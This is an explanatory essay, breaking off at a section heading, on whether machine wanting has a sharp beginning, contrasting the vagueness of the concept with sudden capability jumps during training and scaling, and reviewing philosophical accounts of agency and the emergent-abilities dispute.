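# Whether machine wanting has a sharp starting point, in concept and in training

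## What are the two questions about where wanting begins?

Wanting is having a desire or goal of one's own that helps explain what one does. People want things in this sense, and most people would say that dogs do too. Engineers build artificial systems that play games, steer simulated robots and carry out long tasks on computers, and some behave as if they wanted something. People disagree about whether any of these systems wants anything, partly because theories of wanting differ. Some theories require only the right pattern of behaviour, while others require particular internal states or feeling.

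If a machine could want something, asking where its wanting began could mean two things, which people often confuse. The first question is whether the concept "wants" has a sharp cutoff, a line that determines for every possible case whether the concept applies. The second is whether goal-directed capacities, such as planning ahead or adjusting to obstacles, appear suddenly as developers train a model or build larger ones.

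Suppose that a laboratory trains a model to move through a simulated maze and saves 100 copies of it at even intervals during training. Researchers then give every copy the same test, in which they place a target in the maze, block the most direct route, and count how often the copy reaches the target anyway. The first 70 copies almost never reach it. Copy 75 reaches it in half of its attempts, and from copy 80 onwards nearly every attempt succeeds. Someone could conclude that the model began to want to reach the target at around copy 75.

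That remark mixes a claim about the word with a claim about the model. It implies that "wants" has an exact cutoff, so that copy 74 might fall on one side and copy 75 on the other. It also implies that something in the model changed suddenly between copy 70 and copy 80. The test record is evidence about whether the model changed suddenly, but not about whether the word has an exact cutoff, because a person could accept every number in the record and still think that copies 72 to 77 neither clearly want the target nor clearly don't.

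The maze is invented, but tests of roughly this kind exist. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with an optimal policy, the best possible rule for choosing actions to reach a given goal. The researchers then alter the environment to see how well the goal-directed behaviour holds up.

### Training, loss and scale

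These models are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations, called parameters, start at random values, and training adjusts them automatically. In each training step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs were from the desired ones, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, which researchers can run later.

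A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its loss on a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1, about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5, and zero if *p* was 1. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a program scores the result with a reward, and the update makes actions that earned more reward more probable.

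In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe a family of language models they built so that others could study training. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. A full run took 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total. They saved each model before the first step, after every 1,000 steps, and at ten extra points in the first 512 steps, for a total of 154 checkpoints.

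Scale means the size of a model, its training data or the computation used to train it. The Pythia models differ in size, and therefore in computation, but share the same data. One finding about them depends on both training time and scale. After 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose terms had occurred more often in the training text. Smaller models largely lacked this correlation throughout training.

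### Cutoffs belong to concepts, changes to things

"Prime number" has a sharp cutoff, since every whole number either is one or is not. Most everyday words have no such cutoff. A concept is vague when it has borderline cases, where neither "it applies" nor "it does not" is clearly right. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) uses the example of "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but some people fall in between. Counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald, because neither the concept nor the way people use the word fixes an exact number.

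Not every unclear case is borderline in this strong sense. The entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle, from cases that are unclear only relative to some means of settling them. The maximum height of a short man is an example of the absolute kind. With machines, it is easy to mistake one kind for the other. Copy 75 in the maze might be unclear only because nobody has looked inside it, in which case further research could settle the question. It would show that "wants" is vague only if it remained unclear after researchers had learned everything about it.

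A property is graded when it comes in degrees, whether or not anyone draws a cutoff on the scale. Age and height are both graded, but "aged 18 or over" is sharp while "tall" is vague. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm should be called tall. The entry describes two ways to model the word. With a fixed threshold, the graph of "tall" against height is a single step. If the threshold instead varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the graph is an S-curve, and a man of 170 cm exceeds the threshold about 2% of the time, a man of 180 cm half the time and a man of 190 cm about 98% of the time.

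The success rate in the maze example is also an S-curve when plotted against training. But that curve shows how one model's performance changed, while the curve for "tall" shows how a word applies to men of different heights. A steep section in the maze curve is therefore not evidence of how precise a word is.

A change in a measured quantity is sudden if it is large and happens over a small part of training or scale. It is smooth if it is spread over much of training or scale, with intermediate values along the way. Whether a change is sudden or smooth can therefore depend on which quantity is measured. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows smoothly with practice, while the probability of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises sharply. Much of the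 dispute over emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, is about this choice of quantity.

Because one pair of terms describes concepts and the other describes changes, the answers can combine in any way.

| | Smooth change | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharp cutoff** | Reaching legal adulthood at 18 | Switching on a lamp |
| **Vague concept** | Building a heap of sand grain by grain | Shaving off a full head of hair |

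The lamp is the simple case, since its light comes on at once and an ordinary switch leaves no doubt about whether it is on. Adulthood is less simple. A person's legal status changes on a particular birthday, but judgement and independence grow gradually before and after it, so the suddenness comes entirely from where legislators put the line. With a heap, there is neither a drawn line nor a sudden change. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, gives the old paradox that results. A million grains make a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, so that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is also a heap, which is absurd.

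Shaving one's head combines a sudden change with a vague concept, the combination people overlook most easily. Within ten minutes a man goes from clearly not bald to clearly bald, which is sudden by the standard of a lifetime. But "bald" remains as vague as ever, since no one could name the stroke of the razor that made the difference. The model in the maze could be like this, or it could belong in any of the other three cells. Deciding which requires analyzing the concept of wanting as well as measuring the model.

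### Sudden along which axis?

Researchers report jumps along three different axes, and the word "sudden" means something different on each.

One question is when wanting begins during training. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained simulated foragers that had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in a large grid world. Early in training the agents stayed close to where they started. At around 20,000 training iterations, several measures of behaviour shifted abruptly: the agents travelled further, balanced food against water more strategically and made tools much more often. Over the same training, their defence against predators improved only gradually, and the reward curve, which most researchers look at, only partly showed the shift.

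How sudden a change looks also depends on how often researchers save the model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle game, saving it every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. That is frequent by the standards of the field, but a gradual change that took half a million moves would still appear in their data as a single jump.

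To study the effect of scale, researchers compare separate models. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different depths, meaning numbers of layers of calculation, to steer simulated robots to a commanded location. They scored each network by how many of 1,000 time steps the robot spent near its goal. Performance often jumped at a critical depth instead of rising steadily with each added layer. The jump came at 8 layers in one maze and at 64 in another. With 4 layers, a human-shaped robot fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. The main comparison tested only depths of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so the jump "at 64" could lie anywhere from 33 to 64 layers, and testing the depths in between might have shown a gradual rise.

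Wang and colleagues trained each depth from its own random starting point, so no network in that experiment turned into a deeper one. The jump is a difference between networks of neighbouring depths, much like a difference one might find between the adult brains of related species.

The remaining axis is further training, in which developers train a finished model again for some purpose. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest record of this. The study began with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already trained language model, and a family of puzzles in which the model must write a small program, in a notation invented for the experiment, that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model failed every puzzle, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions produced no improvement, because no attempt ever earned a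 reward.

The team therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the fraction of test cases it passed. Learning started but levelled off after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still below 1%. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, the rate of complete solutions stayed under 1%, or fewer than eight of the 768 attempts at each step. Then it rose sharply, and the finished model solved essentially the whole family.

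Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, a word first used for a network's late jump from memorising its training examples to getting new ones right. Their curve has the same shape as the one in the maze example, but it measures puzzle-solving, so it provides little evidence about goals. The model may also have been changing during the flat stretch. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses similar training on mixed easy and hard tasks and proves that long plateaus and rapid rises follow from the set-up. Its explanation is that updates from the easier tasks keep sharpening the network's internal features while the reward on the harder task is still close to zero.

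Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only sharpens skills a language model already has, in which case further training would bring out a skill without starting it. Sun and colleagues take their result as evidence against this, since their model had no measurable success before the training. They add that with easier problems or weaker set-ups, reinforcement learning mostly does just sharpen. Someone who finds that a model pursues a goal after further training has to ask whether the training started the goal or brought out one that was already there.

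Only training time and further training involve changes to a single system, and beginning to want is a change of that kind. If a 10-billion-parameter model passed some test of wanting and a 1-billion-parameter model failed it, the larger one would still have begun to want during its own training, and might have done so gradually.

### A ladder of purposive behaviour

Wanting may also have no single beginning. A thermostat does something a little like pursuing a goal when it turns the heating on and off to keep a room warm enough, and one can imagine a series of cases between it and a person who saves for retirement. Daniel Dennett proposed such a series for living things, a tower of four levels, which Godfrey-Smith (2018) sets out and criticises in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures also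 learn by trial and error during their lives, Popperian creatures can try out an action internally before risking it, and Gregorian creatures draw on what others have discovered, above all through language. Godfrey-Smith finds that the lower part of the tower holds up fairly well, because a survey of invertebrate learning suggests that the animals that learn from reward are a subset of those that can learn that one event predicts another. Higher up, he thinks the tower gives way to branching paths, with abstraction, causal reasoning and social learning appearing in no fixed order. The boundaries between levels are also unclear. Nematode worms avoid food that has made them sick, which might be learning from consequences or simple association. Dennett sometimes counted fish as Popperian, whereas Godfrey-Smith, who requires an animal to assess consequences internally, is confident only about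 people. Machines may fit the tower even less well than animals do, since a language model trains on an enormous amount of human writing, which belongs to the top level, before it gets any reward for anything it does.

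## Does the concept of wanting have a sharp cutoff?

None of the main accounts of wanting gives the concept a sharp cutoff. Several settle many cases, but they rely on words such as "learns", "well explained" or "robust", which have borderline cases of their own. Philosophers called epistemicists hold that vague words have exact cutoffs that nobody can discover. If they are right, "wants" has one too, but nobody could use it to decide whether copy 75 of the model in the maze counts as wanting.

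Most of these accounts are about agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats pursuing goals as interchangeable with acting on preferences or wants. Not everyone would agree, since pursuing a goal might require less than wanting it, but treating the two alike for now makes the accounts easier to compare.

### Learning as the dividing line

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that behaviour counts as action only if learning has shaped it in the right way. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions. A type of internal state must correlate with a feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce an output when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A bird that tries red pellets and finds them tasty meets all three. Its visual system enters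 a particular state when red pellets are in view, and the taste strengthens the link between that state and pecking.

A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks the temperature and turns on the heating. But an engineer built the link between that state and the heating, so the thermostat does not act in Dretske's sense. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, does not act in this sense either, because its link to the season came from evolution. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why the link has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin replies that an agent should have some independence from whatever its designer put into it, though he concedes that a full defence would take more than this.

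Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's theory is too permissive. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to answer "panda" when an internal pattern that correlates with pandas was active, so it meets all three conditions. But Butlin thinks it pursues nothing and only performs a function, as a heart does. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct answer after every attempt and the network's answer doesn't affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, an output can change what the system encounters next, and the reward may come many steps later. Butlin therefore requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how much an output contributes to reward over a whole episode.

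He illustrates this with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. It used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the program computes an error:

R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less, and Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. The program then moves the old estimate in the direction of the error.

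Suppose a player must pick up a key, which earns nothing, and then open a door, which earns 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. In the first game, the estimate for the key stays at 0 and the estimate for the door rises to 5. In the second, the error for the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25, even though picking up the key has never earned a point. The key's estimate reaches 4.5 after the third game and about 6.2 after the fourth, and keeps climbing towards 9.

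Suppose the player can also take a coin, which it already values at 3, but only by giving up the key. A player that always takes the action with the highest estimate would choose the coin after two games and the key after three. Someone could say that the player began to want the key when its estimate for the key first rose above zero, or when it would first give up the coin for the key. Both cutoffs are exact, like "aged 18 or over", so wanting could be graded and still have a sharp cutoff. But the ordinary meaning of "wants" gives no reason to prefer either cutoff to the other, or to some third one.

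Butlin does not choose such a point, concluding instead that reinforcement learners "become agents gradually as they learn", because learning gradually explains more of what they do. A system that developers freeze after training remains an agent, since its outputs still result from that learning. He also considers counting anything that can learn in this way as an agent. That would give a much sharper line, because engineers know whether a learning program is running. But the maze model would then be an agent before its first training step, while it still moved at random, and would stop being one when its developers froze it.

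Because Butlin's condition concerns a system's history, behaviour alone cannot show whether the system meets it. Engineers could record what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The copy would behave identically, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human that came together by chance would not be an agent at first. Readers who find this hard to believe have a reason to doubt that history matters so much. If Butlin is right, test results like those in the maze example could not establish that wanting had begun, however steeply the curve rose.

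The word "learns" is harder to apply to language models. Butlin argues that a model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its outputs in training never affect its next inputs. Developers often then train such a model with rewards for whole answers, in which each word becomes part of the input for the next. That seems to satisfy his condition. However, a model might be trained almost entirely on prediction and very little on reward, and both would then influence every sentence it writes. The influence of reward is a matter of degree, and "as a result of learning" does not specify how much is enough.

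### Searching ahead

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes a more demanding form of agency. Some reinforcement learners use a model of their environment to search forward through the consequences of possible actions, and he thinks it reasonable to say that these systems act for reasons. R-Max, an algorithm he discusses in the earlier paper, is a clear example. It keeps one table that predicts the next state for each action in each state, and another that predicts the reward in each state. To choose an action, it checks every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action of the sequence with the most predicted reward.

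R-Max's model of its environment is easy to identify because a programmer set aside a table for it. Still, it can be unclear whether the system has a model at all. It has one if every entry in the table is correct and lacks one if the entries are random, but someone could corrupt a good table one entry at a time, as in the paradox of the heap, and no single change would be the one that left the system without a model. Neural networks are harder because nobody sets aside a place for the model, so researchers have to look for signs of planning inside the trained network.

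Dung thinks that acting for reasons takes more than forward search. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in some simpler way. Someone who adopted his standard would place the start of acting for reasons later than Butlin does, and would need to say how much reflection is enough.

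### Wanting as the best explanation

Dennett, who proposed the tower of creatures, also defended a view that Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. To want something, a system needs neither a history of learning nor any particular machinery. Lederman and Mahowald say that such an explanation is good when its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out.

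They compare an apple with a person buying coffee. Saying that the apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts almost nothing, because there is no independent way to tell when an apple has that desire. Gravity is a much better explanation. The person's desire for coffee lets us predict other things, for example that they won't want more after several cups and may want some again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate still, but nobody could use it to predict whether a friend will want coffee.

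Many very simple systems meet this standard. Lederman and Mahowald point out that rabbits, spiders and fish have desires on this view and on many others. Dung, who uses Dennett's approach for the lowest level of agency, includes bacteria because they reliably avoid harmful substances, and chess programs because the best way to predict them is sometimes to suppose that they aim to capture the queen. He excludes pocket calculators because there is no state that they keep seeking out. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the view ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. An interpretationist can reply that so many systems have desires on this view because such desires need not involve feeling or intelligence.

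The definition uses "if and only if", but the word "well" leaves its boundary open. Lederman and Mahowald say that an explanation must do sufficiently well on the three criteria taken together, and that the standard may depend on the rival explanations. They give no weights for trading accuracy against ease of use. Their treatment of mistakes shows how this leaves the boundary open. Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model replies, with no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. One can still usefully attribute that belief to the model, because it predicts that the model will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's answers about Lu became radically inconsistent, then "at some point" the attribution would stop explaining them well. They do not say where that point lies, and one more inconsistent answer would rarely make the difference.

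Lederman and Mahowald hold that ELIZA, an early chatbot, had no desires, even though it might fool someone for an hour, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing desires to it. They draw a similar contrast between today's language models and older programs that chose each word from the few words before it. People could understand directly why an older program produced a given word, whereas an explanation of a modern model in terms of its training and internal numbers may be accurate but is very hard to use. Across the range of models between the two, the simple explanation gets gradually worse and the explanation by beliefs and desires gets gradually better.

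Lederman and Mahowald argue that this does not make a system's desires depend on how much scientists know, because people can be wrong about which explanation is good, as someone who thought that apples wanted to fall was. They also expect research into the insides of language models to produce explanations like those of neuroscience, which are too unwieldy to replace talk of beliefs. That prediction could be wrong, and a simple, accurate rival theory of a model would count against its having desires, as it did for ELIZA.

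### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame, a set of four choices made by whoever is judging. The judge chooses a boundary between the system and its surroundings, the causes to consider when asking whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones, and the kinds of change in behaviour that count as adapting.

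Each choice can alter the answer. One could draw the boundary of a neural network that learns by reinforcement around all of its layers and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. One could describe a fixed rule that maps situations to actions as adapting, since its output changes with its input, or as never adapting, since it always does the same thing in the same situation. The choice about goals matters most for wanting. The behaviour of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock's behaviour fits the goal of rolling downhill. More generally, in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, if the reward is zero everywhere, every behaviour is equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with pursuing that reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine a system's goal, and the judge has to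 add some principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

Being relative is different from being vague. "Tall" is relative because a man may be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. It is also vague because, even among jockeys, some are neither clearly tall nor clearly not. Similarly, two people could disagree about whether a model wants something because they chose different frames, and each could still face borderline cases within their own frame. If a frame were completely precise, agency would have a sharp cutoff within it, but the cutoff could be different in another frame.

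How much this matters depends on whether the choice of frame is arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues say. Their argument is informal, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a method for choosing among them to later work. They suggest that Dennett's appeal to usefulness could become such a method. Dung goes further and says that goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour, which an observer discovers by treating the system as having goals. That reply seems strong for the rock, because crediting it with a goal adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. But it would leave the question open for a system whose behaviour we could predict about equally well with either of two frames.

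### Profiles instead of a single scale

Dung doubts that agency is a single quantity. He describes five dimensions and places each system on all of them. Goal-directedness is seeking certain states and maintaining them despite disturbance. Autonomy is starting one's own behaviour and learning about the world without depending on what a designer supplied. Efficacy is affecting the world without someone else's help. Planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time, and intentionality is acting for reasons.

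A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. Dung describes a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, as an agent who lacks efficacy but is unimpaired on the other four dimensions. He says language models without added tools have no efficacy because they only produce text, and that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt. Both judgements concern particular designs, and developers have since connected language models to code editors and web browsers.

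Dung counts A as having more agency than B only if A scores at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. Under this rule, the question of which of two systems has more agency often has no answer. The Go-playing program AlphaGo can plan and a bacterium cannot, but a bacterium acts on the physical world unaided and AlphaGo does not, so neither has more agency than the other. If wanting is like this, no single scale runs from the thermostat to the person, and nobody can set a cutoff by choosing a point on such a scale.

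Dung nevertheless keeps a lower boundary, arguing that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all. On his definition, a system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them despite disturbances. "Many" is vague, and Dung expects borderline cases. He asks only that an account give a clear answer for most kinds of beings. That is a reasonable standard for living things, because there are gaps between species. Training leaves smaller gaps, since anyone can save another checkpoint between two existing ones. Borderline cases may therefore be far more common among machines than in nature.

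The accounts also disagree about cases that are not borderline at all.

| System | Dretske: learned responses | Butlin: learned for later reward | Dung: minimal goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No |
| Scarlet gilia | No | No | Yes |
| Hand-programmed chess player | No | No | Yes |
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model trained only to predict text | Yes | No | Yes |

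Some entries apply a condition to a system that the condition's author did not discuss. For example, AlexNet fails Dung's condition on the assumption that, like a calculator, it does not seek out any state. Dung himself says that the best way to predict the behavior of a sufficiently complex text-predicting model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately, while Butlin says that such a model has no goals. Neither regards it as a borderline case. They mean different things by having a goal, so more facts about the model would not settle their disagreement. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue more generally that assumptions of this kind, which researchers often leave unstated, determine what they count as evidence.

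### How stable is stable enough?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein note that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. Rather than choose one theory, they ask whether language models have both the representations and the dispositions.

They find strong evidence for representations. One of their examples is a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a separate small program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves. When the researchers left every game that began with a particular one of them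 out of the training data, the model played those games as well as the others. This is evidence that the model keeps track of a board, but not that it wants to win.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have dispositions to act. As evidence that they do, they cite coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents divide a task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails, so it is natural to describe them as wanting to meet the user's specification. As evidence against, they note that the goals come from the user, that each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and that training may have produced a patchwork of competing tendencies rather than a unified set of desires. The point about users is the weakest of these, since an employee who adopts an employer's goal also gets it from outside.

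They think instability is the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. They offer two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another doesn't. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation.

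Researchers could partly measure how robustly a model pursues an end by rewording a request in 100 ways and counting how often the model pursues the same end. If nobody has run this test, the case is unclear only for lack of data, and running it would help. A count of 98 or 5 would leave little to argue about. But if the count were 60, people could still disagree about whether that is robust, and no further test would settle the disagreement.

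Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, warn against reading too much into failures. Children give irrelevant answers, invent things and walk away in the middle of a conversation, and no one concludes that they lack desires. This is a good reason not to require near-perfect consistency, but it does not settle how much consistency is needed. Any theory that ties desires to behaviour must require some, because otherwise attributing a desire would predict nothing.

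Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. In that case it might be better to design new concepts.

### Quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2026) argues that the language models people interact with are at least "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire for something if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as showing a desire for it. Interpretationists use the same condition for desire itself. People who disagree about real desire can therefore still agree that a system has quasi-desires. An interpretationist can add that these are desires, while a follower of Dretske can withhold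 judgement on that until they know how the system learned.

Chalmers also holds that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. This resembles the suggestion that each conversation involves a different agent. It also makes instability less of a problem, since behaviour then needs to be consistent only within one conversation. If the quasi-agent exists only in a conversation, its quasi-desires begin there, although training determined which ones it could have.

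Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA could also be said to have had a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. He feels that ELIZA differs from a modern language model in kind, not just in degree, and thinks that philosophers will eventually have to say whether a given quasi-belief is a real one. Whether ELIZA had the quasi-desire depends on what makes a scheme of interpretation appropriate. It did if the scheme only has to fit ELIZA's side of a short conversation, but not if the scheme also has to do better than rival explanations, as Lederman and Mahowald require for real desires. A researcher who reports that a checkpoint has quasi-desires can therefore set aside the dispute about real desire, but still has to decide how good the fit must be.

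## Do abilities really appear suddenly as language models grow?

Even if the word "wants" has no sharp cutoff, the abilities a model would need to want something could still appear suddenly as developers build larger models. In 2022 many researchers came to believe that abilities in general appear this way. Their evidence came from arithmetic, exam questions and word puzzles, not from goals. The dispute over that evidence showed that a test can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, and a test of wanting could do the same.

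### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. A language model's loss falls along a predictable curve as the model grows, and the formula for that curve is called a scaling law. On some tasks, though, scores did not seem to follow a similar pattern. They stayed at the level of random guessing through several sizes of model and then rose well above it, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. Wei and colleagues compared this to a phase transition, an abrupt change of state at a critical value, as in boiling.

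On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On TruthfulQA, whose makers chose questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, DeepMind's Gopher models beat chance only at the largest size, 280 billion parameters, and then by more than 20 percentage points.

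In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of similar design, which failed to beat chance at 62 billion parameters but succeeded at 540 billion, so greater scale seems to have been enough.

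Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in techniques for improving a model's performance. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped with multi-step problems only at around 100 billion parameters. Further training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved models with around 100 billion.

The model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher beat chance on many subjects at 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, did so at 70 billion, with about the same amount of training computation. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the sizes further.

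How abrupt the rise looks also depends on whether the horizontal axis is logarithmic. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores for three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Researchers normally plot scale logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width, and on such a graph the score rises sharply at the end. On an ordinary axis the three points lie close to a straight line. The logarithmic axis is a reasonable choice because scaling laws look simple on it. The series has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we cannot tell from these scores how the rise happened.

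### All-or-nothing scoring

The best-known objection is in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the models.

Their argument starts from the loss. As the loss falls smoothly with scale, *p*, the probability the model gives to the right token, rises smoothly too. But on many tasks a model earns a point only if every token of its answer is right. If an answer has *k* tokens, and each is right with probability *p* regardless of the others, then the chance that the whole answer is right is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times:

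accuracy ≈ *p*ᵏ

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens to expect out of 20 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

A model that goes from 10 wrong tokens to 4 has improved a great deal, but its accuracy is still about 1%. Most of the rise in accuracy comes while *p* moves from 0.90 to 0.99. Someone who saw only the last column would think the model had learned nothing for a long time and then learned the task all at once. With longer answers, accuracy stays flat for longer and rises at a larger scale.

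The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. A model that gets one digit of a sum wrong may well get the next one wrong too. They use the formula because the curves it produces resemble the published ones.

Small tests make the flat stretch look flatter. A model with 1% accuracy has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 50-question test, and it is easy to mistake that zero for a complete lack of ability. Having few large models in a series makes the later rise look steeper, because nobody sees the intermediate scores.

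Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to reach the right answer, the jump disappeared and performance improved steadily with size. When they generated more questions, every model beat chance even on accuracy, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

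Both scores were applied to the same outputs, so the difference between the curves must come from the scoring. The experiment is weaker evidence that the models' underlying improvement was smooth. It included only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the improvement could have been abrupt between the sizes tested.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases used either exact string match, which gives a point only for a perfect answer, or multiple choice grade, which gives a point only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. BIG-Bench often applies several scores to the same task, and the jumps rarely appeared under the others, so the 92% doesn't just reflect how often those two scores were used. For Google's LaMDA models, Schaeffer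 and colleagues took tasks with a jump under multiple choice grade and rescored them using the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The jumps disappeared.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they introduced a new score, the share of photographs whose error was below a cutoff they chose. With certain cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly when the networks reached a particular size. Similar scores made networks' ability to recognise handwritten characters look "emergent" too.

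Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported sudden jumps in language models' abilities are not genuine, and they allow that others might be. Schaeffer put it more strongly to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, saying that the mirage of sudden abilities exists only because of the choice of metric.

### When every step has to be right

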